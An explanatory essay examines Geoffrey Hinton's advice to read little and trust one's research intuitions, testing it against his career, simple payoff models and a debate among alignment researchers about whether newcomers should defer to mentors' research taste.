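# Geoffrey Hinton's research advice: read a little, then trust your intuitions

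## What did Hinton advise, and where did the advice come from?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-born computer scientist, now professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, who has worked on neural networks since 1972. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights. Today's chatbots and image recognisers are neural networks. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

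In 2017, Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng interviewed Hinton and asked how people should break into deep learning, the branch of AI that trains networks with many layers. Hinton mostly talked about how to do research. He said to read a little, find something that everybody seems to be doing wrong, and keep working on it when people object. Many researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend) give newcomers nearly the opposite advice, which is to let someone with better research taste choose or rank their projects for the first few years.

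Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to choose or which result to pursue. Deference means acting on another person's judgement because they are better placed to judge, even where one's own differs. An inside view is one's own detailed model of why a line of research should work, rather than a conclusion taken from experts. Hinton himself talks about intuition, a quick sense that an idea is right, wrong or promising that comes before one can fully argue for it. A newcomer is someone in roughly their first three years of research.

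### What he told Ng

The interview was the first in a series that Ng made for five online courses. Ng (2017), in *Announcing My New Deep Learning Specialization on Coursera*, invited anyone with "basic machine learning knowledge" to enrol and promised career advice from leaders in the field. So at least some viewers were not complete beginners, but presumably few had done any research. Hinton also had not seen their work, so he could not fit his advice to each of them as a supervisor can with a student.

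Hinton first advised researchers to look at the literature but not to "read too much of it". He knew this was unusual, and said most people recommend several years of reading before starting on one's own ideas. He accepted that they may be right about some researchers, but his own advice was for "creative researchers". He did not explain how researchers can tell whether they are creative in this sense, which is awkward for newcomers, who have had little chance to find out.

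The next step is to notice something that "everybody is doing wrong". At this stage Hinton asks only for a feeling that something is off. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a later podcast interview, his example was that most people expect adding noise to a neural network to make it work worse. In dropout, a technique that is now standard, the programmer silences a random half of the network's units for each training example. This hurts performance in the short term, but after a full course of training the network handles new cases better, because its units cannot rely on elaborate arrangements with particular other units.

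Hinton told Ng that the next step is to work out how to do it right. He said little about how, but he described some of his method in the Sana interview. He tries to spell out why the accepted view feels wrong, then writes a small program in which it visibly fails. He prefaced this with a warning that scientists' theories about how they work probably have little to do with the truth. The warning also applies to the 2017 advice, since Hinton was describing his own habits from memory, after they had worked.

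Hinton told Ng that when people say an idea is no good, the researcher should "just keep at it". In support, he argued that one's intuitions are either good or not, and he added that scornful rejection can be a sign of a really good idea, "unless you're wrong". He gave no rule for when to stop, but he did seven years later. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he told young researchers to hold on to an idea that differs from what everyone else believes until they have figured out why it is wrong, and said that most such ideas are wrong. This advice is more demanding than what he told Ng, because the researcher has to look for the flaw.

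His last piece of advice on method was never to stop programming. He said that a weak student who is given something to try will report that it didn't work, when the real cause was some small decision that the student never realised was crucial. His example of a strong student was Yee Whye Teh, who could make anything work. Hinton once told Teh that a task he had given him could not possibly succeed. Teh replied that he had seen this straight away, assumed Hinton meant something else, and got a result. Programming skill also matters for persistence, because a bad idea and a badly coded good idea look the same from the outside, and someone who cannot tell them apart cannot know whether to keep going.

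Many people will have met the advice in a shorter form. The course's publisher, deeplearning.ai, headlined its summary page, *Heroes of Deep Learning*, "Read enough to develop your intuitions, then trust your intuitions." The publisher's list of the series, *AI Heroes*, dates that post to August 2018, a year after the courses opened. The headline is close to a line Hinton said near the end of the exchange, but it leaves out his qualifiers about creative researchers and about people for whom years of reading may be right, as well as his "unless you're wrong".

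### The advisor who disagreed with him

Hinton told Ng that the advice to read little came from his own PhD advisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Longuet-Higgins was a distinguished theoretical chemist who gave up a Cambridge chair in 1967 to study the mind at Edinburgh. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes him as valuing computers as a tool for understanding the brain and having little interest in AI for its own sake. The University of Edinburgh's obituary, *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins*, calls him "a tough supervisor" and says that invited speakers wilted under his comments.

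In a 2024 interview for a University of Edinburgh history project, Hinton recalled that his advisor, Longuet-Higgins, used to say "reading rots the mind". Longuet-Higgins would work out how to solve a problem and only then check the literature to see whether somebody had already done so. The version Hinton gave Ng instead starts with a little reading and has no check at the end. Hinton was also more guarded in 2024. He said the method "isn't really advisable as a research technique", that it happened to suit his personality, and that it works if you have good friends who do read. He seldom reads original neuroscience papers and instead talks to Terry Sejnowski, a long-standing collaborator who, he said, has "read everything".

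Hinton and his advisor, Longuet-Higgins, disagreed almost completely about what to work on. Hinton had gone to Edinburgh because Longuet-Higgins had published interesting work on neural networks as a model of memory. David Willshaw, an earlier student of Longuet-Higgins, had built the group's associative net, a simple network that stores pairs of patterns, which he describes in his own University of Edinburgh interview. But at about the time Hinton arrived, Longuet-Higgins switched to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and reasons by applying rules to them. Hinton told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning* (2026), that Longuet-Higgins then spent five years trying to persuade him to give up neural networks.

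Other researchers in the field agreed with Longuet-Higgins. In the early 1960s Frank Rosenblatt had published a learning procedure for the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. If any setting of the weights solved the problem, the procedure would find one. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for many problems no such setting exists. A perceptron cannot even compute whether two binary inputs are the same. Networks with more layers can, but nobody around Hinton knew how to train them. Meanwhile, symbolic AI had a striking success with Terry Winograd's thesis, which described a program that could follow English instructions to move coloured blocks in a simulated world.

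Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he had nothing working in six months, and when the six months were up he would ask for six more. He told the University of Edinburgh that most of his meetings with Longuet-Higgins were shouting matches. He thinks he survived only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to throw him out. Steve Isard, a more junior researcher in the group, also helped. He in effect took over as Hinton's advisor and steered him towards a simpler problem, recognising handwritten characters.

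Hinton showed this persistence in 1973, when fellow students told him that neural networks were hopeless because they could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through, finishes the inner job and resumes the outer one where it left off. He built a network that could do this using the same units and weights for both jobs. A short-term memory, held in rapidly changing weights, restored the earlier state after the inner job. To draw a capital I, for example, the network would first draw a T, then restore its earlier state of drawing an I and add the bottom stroke. Hinton gave his first talk on this work. By his account, nobody understood why he would bother, since an ordinary programming language could already do recursion.

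Funding for all kinds of AI then ran short in Britain. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, whom the Science Research Council had commissioned to review the field, reported that research aimed at building intelligent machines had achieved little. Bushell recounts that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly afterwards. Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. When Hinton finished his thesis, there were almost no academic AI jobs to apply for in Britain, and he left for San Diego, where David Rumelhart and Don Norman thought neural networks were worth considering.

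Neural networks had a revival in the mid-1980s and then fell out of favour again. The networks of the time solved small problems, such as reading digits, and vision researchers objected that this was not real vision. Hinton told Mitchell that the main thing missing was data and computing power, and that he and his colleagues did not realise it. By 2012 both were available. Researchers had assembled ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and a contest based on it, and graphics chips made for video games ran neural networks about thirty times faster. Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network later known as AlexNet. The best existing systems left the right label out of their top five guesses about 25% of the time, while AlexNet did so 15 or 16% of the time. Some of the most vigorous opponents of neural networks conceded after seeing the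 result.

Hinton accepted his advisor's view on how much to read but rejected it on the larger question of what to study, and by his own account he was right both times.

### Is it wise to read so little?

The argument for reading only a little is that a person who has seen the usual solution finds it hard to think of another. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that it helps a lot to consider how you would solve a problem before learning how people normally solve it. For example, when he was a student, everyone told him that Minsky and Papert had proved neural networks to be nonsense, but the proof covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. People also believed that a deeper network would get trapped in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though much better settings exist. Hinton says people repeated this for many years without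 ever checking whether a trained network was at a local optimum.

This is Hinton's own account of an argument he won, and it doesn't quite support his conclusion. The students who dismissed neural networks were repeating a summary of Minsky and Papert's book, so they had not necessarily read too much. A careful reading of the book would have shown them how narrow its proof was. Hinton had read Rosenblatt's long and unfashionable *Principles of Neurodynamics* soon after he arrived. Even Longuet-Higgins, who held that reading rots the mind, abandoned neural networks partly because of someone else's thesis. Hinton seems to have benefited from going to an original source that his colleagues had dismissed, which is not the same as reading little.

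The argument against this advice is that people who don't read repeat work that others have already done. Hinton did this with what would have been his first paper. He was excited to find that Rosenblatt's guarantee also held for units with more than two states, and wrote up the result. When somebody pointed out that papers need references, he looked for some and found the proof in a textbook by Nils Nilsson, so the paper went no further. Hinton says that reinventing the result did him good, and it may have. As a schoolboy, Longuet-Higgins also solved a problem about four-dimensional solids that someone else had solved a few months before.

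The same thing happened with backpropagation, the work that made Hinton famous and the method by which nearly all neural networks now learn. It starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would reduce that error. Hinton told Ng that he, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams developed it in early 1982, that it was mainly Rumelhart's idea, and that they later discovered several others had invented it too, including Paul Werbos, who had published it quite a few years earlier. In the same interview, Hinton described his work with Radford Neal on variational methods, which make a hard statistical calculation manageable by using a good approximation. He and Neal had not known that statisticians had done similar work before.

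This ignorance may have set Hinton back years in the case of backpropagation. In 1973 he had to tell his recursion network by hand what every group of units should do at every step, because he had no way to train units in the middle of a network, as backpropagation does. But Hinton says that nobody paid much attention to Werbos's publication, so a student working through the standard reading might well have missed it too. When the method caught on, its success had little to do with who published first. In 1986 Hinton and his colleagues published a paper in *Nature* with a demonstration that impressed a referee. They trained a small network on 104 facts about family trees, and it learned on its own to represent features such as a person's nationality and generation.

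Reinventing something hurts a newcomer more than an established scientist, who loses a little credit. A student can lose a year, or a first paper, as Hinton did. Hinton's remedy is to have friends who have read everything, but a newcomer usually doesn't have a friend as well read as Sejnowski to ask.

In the interview, Ng offered an alternative. He tells people to replicate papers as well as read them, and he pointed out that this limits how many papers they get through, because reproducing results takes so long. Hinton agreed, and said that replicating a paper is how you discover "all the little tricks" needed to make it work. For most newcomers this looks like the better rule. It keeps the reading list short, as Hinton wants, and forces people to test what they have read. Anyone who had trained a deeper network and measured what happened could have questioned the belief about local optima.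 But replication does not prevent duplicated work. A student could reproduce five papers perfectly and still not know about the proof in Nilsson's textbook. To find it, the student would also need to take the step Longuet-Higgins put last, which is to search the literature properly once there is a solution to compare with it.

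## Do Hinton's arguments for trusting your intuitions hold?

Hinton offered Ng "a very good principle" for sticking with an idea that other people reject. Set out by premise, it goes like this:

1. Your intuitions are either good or not good.
2. If they are good, following them will eventually bring success.
3. If they are not good, it doesn't matter what you do.
4. So you might as well trust them.

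He later repeated the argument almost word for word in the Sana interview.

### The payoff from deferring

The argument is attractive because it seems to work even for people who don't know whether their intuitions are good, which includes most newcomers. Its logic is easiest to see in a table.

| | Trust your intuitions | Defer to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intuitions** | Eventual success | Less success |
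| **Bad intuitions** | Failure | Failure |

Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. Trusting your intuitions does better than deferring if they are good and no worse if they are bad, so you don't need to know which they are. But this works only if people with bad intuitions do equally well either way. If they do even slightly better by deferring, the right choice depends on how likely you are to be one of them and how much is at stake in each case.

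Here is the same table with payoffs. The numbers are invented.

| | Trust | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intuitions** | 100 | 30 |
| **Bad intuitions** | 0 | 10 |

Let *p* be the chance that a researcher's intuitions are good. Trusting them is worth 100*p* on average, and deferring is worth 30*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 20*p*. Trusting them is better only if *p* is above 12.5%. For example, trusting is worth 5 and deferring 11 when *p* is 5%, but trusting is worth 20 and deferring 14 when *p* is 20%.

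Hinton's conclusion depends on the value in the bottom right corner being zero instead of 10, in which case trusting your intuitions is the better choice however small *p* is. But the value probably isn't zero, because someone with a poor sense of which ideas are promising can still write good code, run careful experiments and collect useful data for a project that somebody else chose. Hinton told Sana that a lab needs several kinds of student, and that some of his own "aren't that creative" but are technically very strong and will make anything work. It clearly matters whose ideas those students work on.

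A defender of Hinton could instead argue that 100 is too low a value for a breakthrough. If a breakthrough is worth 1,000, trusting your intuitions has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above about 1%, and at 5% its expected value is 50, against 11 for the alternative. I think this is the best case for his advice, but it depends on whether you count the benefit to the field or to the researcher. A field can benefit from twenty people chasing unlikely ideas if one of them succeeds. The other nineteen get nothing, and a newcomer who needs a job after a PhD may reasonably care about that.

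### Hinton's own record

In his first premise, Hinton treats good intuitions as something a person either has or doesn't have. His own career is a good test of this, because few researchers have been so right about something so important, and he talks openly about his mistakes.

Hinton's biggest bet in the 1980s, apart from neural networks themselves, was on the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off partly at random. It learns by comparing how pairs of connected units behave when data drives the network and when it runs freely. Hinton and Sejnowski were convinced that this was how the brain learns. Hinton also co-wrote, with Rumelhart and James McClelland, what became the standard volumes on neural networks, which were mainly about backpropagation. He told Mitchell that he took his name off them almost at the last minute because he had decided that Boltzmann machines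 were the future and backpropagation was "a silly idea". He now calls this a mistake.

But a simplified version of the Boltzmann machine, the restricted Boltzmann machine, was part of the winning entry in a Netflix contest to predict film ratings, and it helped revive interest in neural networks from about 2007. The original work was also one of the reasons Hinton won a Nobel Prize. He told Sana that he was wrong about Boltzmann machines but is glad he spent a long time on them. So the 0 in the bottom left corner of the table may be too low as well, at least for someone with Hinton's technical ability.

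He was also wrong about scale. Sutskever kept saying that bigger networks would work better, and Hinton thought this was "a bit of a copout" because he expected progress to need new ideas. He now says that Sutskever was basically right, although new ideas helped too. Entering the 2012 contest that vindicated neural networks was also Sutskever's idea. Hinton told Mitchell that Sutskever saw that backpropagation would win it and wanted Krizhevsky to do the work, while Hinton "didn't really want to work on it". Hinton contributed several technical ideas, including dropout, but if everyone in the lab had followed his intuition about what to work on, they might not have entered.

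In another case his intuition was good and he failed to follow it. Around 2014 he gave a talk at Google on training very deep networks by initially setting each layer to copy the layer below, which let him train networks with 300 hidden layers. He published one paper on a related use and moved on. Residual networks, which later became a standard design, rest on much the same idea, and he told Ng that he really regretted not pursuing it. This case supports his advice to trust your intuitions.

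Hinton's intuition about unsupervised learning is harder to judge. In this kind of learning, a network finds structure in unlabelled data. In the early 1990s Hinton decided that most human learning must be unsupervised, and his view later led Ng to put a lot of work into it at Google. By 2017 the successes had come from labelled data instead, and Hinton told Ng, "I may have misled you." He still expected unsupervised learning to be crucial in the long run. AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020) reported LeCun's view that self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts missing parts of its own data, had a proven record with language. Chatbots learn most of what they know by predicting the next word. If this counts as unsupervised learning, Hinton's intuition was right but about 25 years early. But in 2017 he had counted predicting the next item in a series as supervised learning,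 so the intuition may instead have been too vague to be right or wrong.

### What became of capsules?

Capsules are the most useful case because Hinton was working on them when he gave the advice. He told Ng that he was back in the state he was used to, where he really believed in an idea, nobody else did, and his papers were getting rejected, but he was going to keep pushing it.

A capsule is a small group of units that together describe one thing in an image, such as a mouth, including its position, angle and size. A mouth capsule and a nose capsule each predict the position and angle of the whole face. If the predictions agree, the parts probably belong to the same face, because such detailed agreement is unlikely by chance. Hinton hoped this would let networks recognise objects from new angles without training on thousands of examples from every angle.

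That autumn he and two colleagues published a working version, CapsNet, which did very well at recognising handwritten digits. The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) quotes him as telling the New York Times, "History is going to repeat itself," and then adding, "I think." In February 2020 he presented a new version at a conference and, AIhub reports, joked that the earlier ones "were all wrong, but this one's right".

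A year later he was much less confident. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) wrote that capsules had some success on small datasets, with considerable effort, but had not scaled well to larger ones. He contrasted them with really practical ideas, "which just want to work". He thought the basic flaw was that each capsule handles one type of part, so the designer or the network has to decide whether, say, a car headlight and an eye are the same type. If they share a capsule, it can't help to tell a car from a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't use their similar positions within the whole. In a footnote, Hinton added that his collaborator Adam Kosiorek had suggested a way round this in 2019, and that he himself had failed to see its importance.

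In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested 121 designs based on CapsNet to see whether the capsules organised themselves into parts and wholes, and found no sign that they did. The connections between capsules were supposed to change with each image, but in the middle layers they barely changed. Many capsules also stopped responding to anything during training. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were still active in the fourth layer. On ImageNet, the benchmark that had made AlexNet famous, the best capsule network of any kind got about 60% of the labels right, compared with about 90% for the best other networks.

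Some researchers are still working on capsules. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) cites many studies in which capsules beat standard image networks on particular applications, and *MSPCaps* (2025) proposes a new design. Neural networks took about forty years to become widely accepted in the field, so it would be rash to rule out capsules after nine, but they have not gained that acceptance so far.

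These cases make the first premise hard to accept. Hinton's intuitions were excellent about neural networks and dropout, poor about scale, and at best premature about capsules. A researcher needs to know whether an intuition is good on the question at hand. Conviction is not much of a guide to that, since Hinton was just as sure about Boltzmann machines as he was about neural networks.

Hinton's other remarks also fit badly with the idea that bad intuitions are hopeless. He told Sana that people use reasoning to correct their intuitions, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved its quick evaluation of a position by looking ahead to check it. If so, it matters a lot what people with bad intuitions do, because some choices could improve their intuitions. He also said that smart students think half of what their advisor tells them is rubbish, listen to the other half, and end up smarter than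 the advisor. The table leaves out this option, which is neither trusting your intuitions nor deferring to your advisor.

### The contrarians nobody interviews

We also mostly hear this kind of advice from people for whom it worked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 newcomers each spend ten years on an idea their field rejects, and 50 of the ideas turn out to be right. Interviewers will talk to some of the 50, who will say truthfully that they trusted their intuitions when everyone told them to stop. The other 950 could say the same, but nobody asks them. To find out whether trusting your intuitions helps, you would have to compare everyone who did so with similar people who deferred to their field.

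Hinton's reasons for trusting himself have the same weakness. In the Nobel Prize interview he described two childhood experiences that helped him keep going. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where everybody believed something he thought was obvious nonsense. He also heard his father discuss continental drift on the radio when nearly all geologists dismissed the theory, which turned out to be correct. He thinks neural networks are the closest parallel he knows to continental drift. Continental drift is a fair example of experts ignoring good evidence, but it is famous because the experts were wrong, and few people remember the theories that geologists were right to dismiss.

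The second premise, that good intuitions eventually bring success, has the same selection problem. Hinton told Ng that John von Neumann and Alan Turing, two founders of computer science, were also more inspired by the brain than by symbolic AI, but died too young for their voices to be heard. By his own standards they had good intuitions, but these did not bring them success on this question. Being early with backpropagation also brought Werbos little success.

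Hinton also needed some luck. He told Sana that in the early days he and his colleagues expected computers to get perhaps 100 times faster, but that they got about a billion times faster. He was right that neural networks could learn complicated things, but his bet succeeded because hardware improved far more than he had predicted. If his forecast had been correct, he might never have been able to show that he was right about neural networks.

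### Is it a good sign when people call your idea nonsense?

Hinton's example of scorn as a good sign was the response to his work with Neal on variational methods. He emailed an explanation to a former student, Peter Brown, who showed it to two colleagues. They said "either this guy's drunk or he's just stupid". The idea turned out to be important. Hinton admitted that his explanation might have been partly to blame for the reaction. If so, the reaction was weak evidence about the idea itself.

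Rejection is a good sign only if experts reject a larger share of good ideas than of bad ones. Suppose that 5% of contrarian ideas are good, and that experts reject 80% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 such ideas, they reject 40 of the 50 good ones and 855 of the 950 bad ones. About 4.5% of the rejected ideas (40 of 895) are good, so a rejected idea is slightly less likely to be good than the original 5%. Of the 105 ideas that experts accept, 10 are good, or about 9.5%.

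With these invented numbers, rejection is only weak evidence against an idea. That seems right for contrarian ideas, since most people in the field already think such ideas are wrong, and one more person saying so adds little. A specific objection is much more useful than a scornful one, because the researcher can check it. Experts can also mislead the researcher when they all share the same mistake, as Hinton thinks they did about local optima. But the researcher needs a reason to think they share a mistake, and the fact that they disagree with the researcher is not enough.

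Hinton's claim can be read more charitably. If people call an idea nonsense, they don't think it is obvious or already known, and probably few of them are working on it. Suppose a popular idea has a 50% chance of being right, but 100 equally able people are competing to make the main discovery, so each has a 0.5% chance of making it. If a rejected idea has only a 4.5% chance of being right but three people are working on it, each has a 1.5% chance. The rejected idea is the better bet for an ambitious researcher, even though it is probably wrong.

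Hinton benefited from this himself. He told Mitchell he was lucky that so few people believed in neural networks, because those few got the really good students who believed in them too. But unpopularity also had disadvantages. Around 2012 he tried to get Toronto's computer science department to hire Russ Salakhutdinov, one of his best students, who had an offer from Harvard. The department refused because, it said, it already had its quota of neural network people. If a candidate with a Harvard offer and Hinton's backing could not get the job, a newcomer with an unpopular idea and no famous supporter should expect worse.

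### The 2024 version

Hinton gave better advice in the Nobel Prize interview, which was to hold on to an unpopular idea until you have "figured out why it's wrong". He explained that there is usually something you haven't thought of or didn't understand, but very occasionally the idea is right, and you will never discover that unless you keep going.

This drops the weakest part of the argument he gave Ng, which divided people into those with good intuitions and those without. It also accepts that even a good researcher will usually be wrong when disagreeing with everyone. And it gives a researcher with a bad idea something worthwhile to do, because finding out exactly why an attractive idea fails teaches you something about the subject, might stop you making the same mistake again, and gives you a reason to stop working on the idea.

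The rule to keep working on an idea until you find its flaw doesn't specify how long to search. Neural networks in the 1990s lacked data and computing power but had no fatal flaw, so a researcher following the rule would have kept going for two decades with little to show for it. Persisting would have been correct, but most newcomers have funding for only a few years. They may also lack the skill to tell a flaw in the idea from a bug in their code.

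Capsules raise a different difficulty. Hinton followed his rule and worked out why they were not scaling. In the same 2021 paper, he proposed a new system, GLOM, which was meant to represent parts and wholes without that flaw. He described it as imaginary because nobody had built it. Proposing it may have been the right decision, but if every flaw leads to a new version, a researcher following the rule would never have a reason to stop.

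In the same answer, Hinton told young researchers to "just ignore what other people say". This is odd advice for someone trying to find out why an idea is wrong, because the people who reject it may already know why. When his fellow students in Edinburgh told him that neural networks couldn't do recursion, Hinton responded by building one that could, rather than ignoring them.

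## Should a newcomer defer to others' research taste first?

In 2021 Toby Shevlane gave newcomers almost the opposite advice to Hinton's. He said that 80 to 100% of a newcomer's project ideas are bad, where an idea means a topic, a way of framing it and some notion of what the results might be. He was finishing a PhD on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle AI, and had spent about two and a half years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He made the claim in an online post that began as an email to the institute's first-year researchers.

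He said that ideally someone senior tells a newcomer what to work on. But senior researchers are short of time, and they don't want to hand their best ideas to someone who may carry them out badly. So he advised newcomers to write out at least ten ideas and ask a more senior person to rank the best few. People who see only one idea tend to be polite about it, so the newcomer learns very little from their reaction.

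Suppose 90% of a newcomer's ideas are bad. If they pick one at random, they have a 10% chance of working on a good idea. If they instead show a list of ten to a mentor who can always spot a good one, the chance rises to about 65%, which is the probability that the list contains at least one good idea. The real gain is smaller, because mentors make mistakes and one person's ideas tend to share the same faults. This is a mild kind of deference, since the newcomer still works on their own idea.

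Shevlane compared newcomers to startup founders, who should show customers a rough product and change course quickly if nobody wants it. He had worked this way himself. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he put aside his planned work and spent a day cataloguing AI researchers' reactions on Twitter. His colleagues were surprisingly excited, so he made GPT-2 a case study in his PhD. His most successful paper grew out of a casual meeting remark that a colleague called really interesting and original.

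But Shevlane also gave a counterexample. His colleagues were lukewarm about an early version of his idea for releasing AI systems safely by controlling access to them. He wrote the paper anyway, and the first draft excited them. He said he now had enough experience to trust his own ideas a little more. That may be right, but his colleagues had also misjudged the idea because it was still rough, as a newcomer's ideas nearly always are.

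### Would this advice hold back the next Hinton?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that young researchers are too varied for one formula. He said some have great ideas and should work on them without adjusting to the taste of most senior researchers. He also thought much of Shevlane's advice was about getting senior people's attention, and that the best early work in AI safety came from curiosity and ignoring authority.

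Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind and did his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. He estimated that more than 95% of incoming students in Berkeley's very selective AI PhD programme have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense. He also predicted that over 80% of those who finish would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones. These figures, like Shevlane's, are personal estimates.

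Shah's reasons are more useful than his percentages. He said that junior researchers often don't know about existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience. He added that clever armchair reasoning rarely makes up for this. If he is right, Hinton's advice never to stop programming is good for newcomers, but his advice to read only a little is risky.

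A third commenter brought up Hinton's interview with Ng. They found the argument for trusting your intuitions suspicious and thought Hinton's experience was a badly biased sample. But they still worried about Shevlane's advice, because people with strong convictions and excellent taste from the start may be responsible for most revolutionary progress. Telling the next Hinton to defer could therefore harm the field, even if the advice would help most people who hear it.

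Shah replied that there are three policies to compare:

- always defer to experts
- defer for about three years, then trust your intuitions
- always trust your intuitions

He favoured the second, and didn't think it was obviously worse than the third even for a young Hinton. He thought Hinton was wrong to give beginners this advice, and said that experts often forget what it was like to be an amateur. Kulveit had a similar explanation, but guessed that Hinton and Shevlane were each advising their own past selves.

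The commenter's worry depends on how the rare exceptional person responds to advice. In a related online discussion, one participant argued that advice should encourage ambition, because the field loses far more when an exceptional person follows cautious advice than when an average person follows bold advice. People are also bad at judging which group they belong to. Another participant replied that exceptional people should be exceptionally good at ignoring bad advice. Hinton did this when he ignored his advisor for five years. But nobody can count the people who would have done something important if they hadn't followed bad advice.

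Kulveit's best objection was that the three years of deferring are long enough to retrain your intuitions, as intended, but also long enough to replace a good question with a worse one that happens to have experts and PhD programmes. His example was quantum physics. He suspects that for decades young physicists who wondered what the theory really meant heard that this was a bad topic and that they should get on with calculating, and that they took the advice and came to find their original question foolish. If so, the foundations of quantum computing may have arrived much later than they could have. A survey of these physicists would not have revealed the problem, because many would have endorsed their new taste.

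Shah thought this sounded like a just-so story and said he didn't know enough physics to judge it. He accepted that people sometimes absorb the culture around them and forget the question they cared about, although he couldn't imagine it happening to him. He would still bet against any particular junior researcher having better intuition than the experts.

Hinton's own PhD is a hard case for Shah's policy. If Hinton had deferred to his advisor, Longuet-Higgins, he would have spent three years on symbolic AI. He might then have gone back to neural networks knowing more about the alternative, or he might have come to share his advisor's taste. Shah said he didn't know enough about Hinton's circumstances to say which advice would have suited him.

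Kulveit's and Shah's estimates were closer than they first seem. Kulveit said that about 20% of the students at ESPR, a selective summer programme, had generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year of university, which means about 80% did not. When the third commenter asked Shah to give more weight to students who went on to do better work, Shah lowered his estimate of the share with bad ideas from over 95% to "probably" over 80%, and added that he didn't have enough data.

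They differed more on what to conclude. Kulveit pointed out that even a large improvement in a student's ideas doesn't show that the student should have deferred, because the ideas might have improved anyway. He would rather ask former students whether they wished they had spent more time on senior people's ideas and less on their own. Shah agreed that this was closer to the right question, but said the answers would be hard to interpret, because many students are too deferential throughout their PhD and could correctly say they should have explored more, even if deferring at the start was right. He predicted that few would say their first-year ideas were good and that they should have ignored their advisor.

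They also argued over examples. Kulveit cited an influential paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained AI systems that themselves search for ways to reach some goal, possibly one their developers didn't intend. Shah replied that its junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an early alignment organisation) and elsewhere. Kulveit also cited a series of online posts by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, which Shah accepted would be a good counterexample if Wentworth was junior when he wrote them.

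Ilya Sutskever fits both views. Hinton told Sana that Sutskever turned up at his office as a young student, and Hinton gave him the *Nature* paper on backpropagation to read. A week later Sutskever said he didn't understand it. Hinton was disappointed until Sutskever explained that he understood the mathematics, but not why Hinton didn't hand the result to a better optimisation method. Hinton and his colleagues took several years to work through that question. So some newcomers have excellent intuitions, but Sutskever had also sought out a mentor and done the reading Hinton gave him.

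### Borrowing a topic from an expert

Shah (2021) thinks it is usually a mistake to defer to experts by taking a topic from one and going away to work on it. *FAQ*, Shah's page of advice for alignment researchers, explains why with a story about Alice, an expert, and Bob, who wants to enter the field. Bob asks what is most valuable to work on, and Alice says "probably robustness of neural networks", meaning how reliably they behave on unusual or hostile inputs.

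Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and which solutions might help, and she has summarised it in one phrase. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve a kind of robustness that Alice didn't mean and that doesn't help alignment. Shah advises Bob to first work out how solving robustness would make AI safer. In the process, Bob may decide that impact regularisation, which penalises an AI system for causing large side effects, is more valuable.

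If Bob had to bet on who was right, he should bet on Alice, who has more experience, but his choice of project depends on what he can do well. Shah gives Bob perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on robustness, because he lacks Alice's reasons for working on it, and a 50% chance on impact regularisation. Robustness is the better choice only if progress on it is worth more than 50 times as much, which is unlikely. Shah concludes that senior researchers are "a tool for deciding what to think about, rather than what to believe".

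A reader of the exchange under Shevlane's post noticed that this looks like advice not to defer, but the *FAQ* also says that junior researchers should generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects, and that Shah has very rarely seen a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's. Shah answered that Alice gives Bob about five minutes, while the senior people in Shevlane's account give several hours in total. He would not recommend taking an idea from a senior researcher and working on it without further feedback.

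Shah later said he should add a third option, in which Bob works on Alice's research programme while she mentors him. He thought this would probably do more good than either of the others. Suppose regular meetings with Alice raise Bob's chance of useful work on robustness from 1% to 30%, an invented figure. Robustness is then the better choice if progress on it is worth more than about 1.7 times as much as progress on the alternative. Bob's chance rises because Alice can correct him when he drifts towards the wrong kind of robustness, though her opinion of the topic hasn't changed.

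So it is reasonable to act on an expert's judgement when the expert will be there to correct the work, and much less so when the newcomer has only a topic. This also fits the *FAQ*'s distinction between research leads, who set the direction, and research helpers, who carry out projects that leads propose. A helper can do good work using someone else's inside view, but Shah said he couldn't immediately think of anyone who had done great independent safety research without an inside view of their own.

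Mentors also help newcomers find out whether they are suited to research. Another reader of Shevlane's post pointed out that other people's enthusiasm is a poor guide to this, because most early ideas are bad and the reaction to any one is partly chance. A supervisor who watches someone work for many months has better evidence. Hinton's argument to Ng was meant for people who don't know whether their intuitions are good, and a mentor can help them find out.

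### Learning taste from a mentor

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside neural networks, argued in a 2025 essay that people mostly learn taste, although talent matters. He compares this to training a neural network, which starts with poor settings and needs a lot of good examples. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months to learn whether the project was a good idea. So people learn to design experiments much faster than to choose problems, and Nanda thinks it is normal to rely heavily on mentors or established research directions at first.

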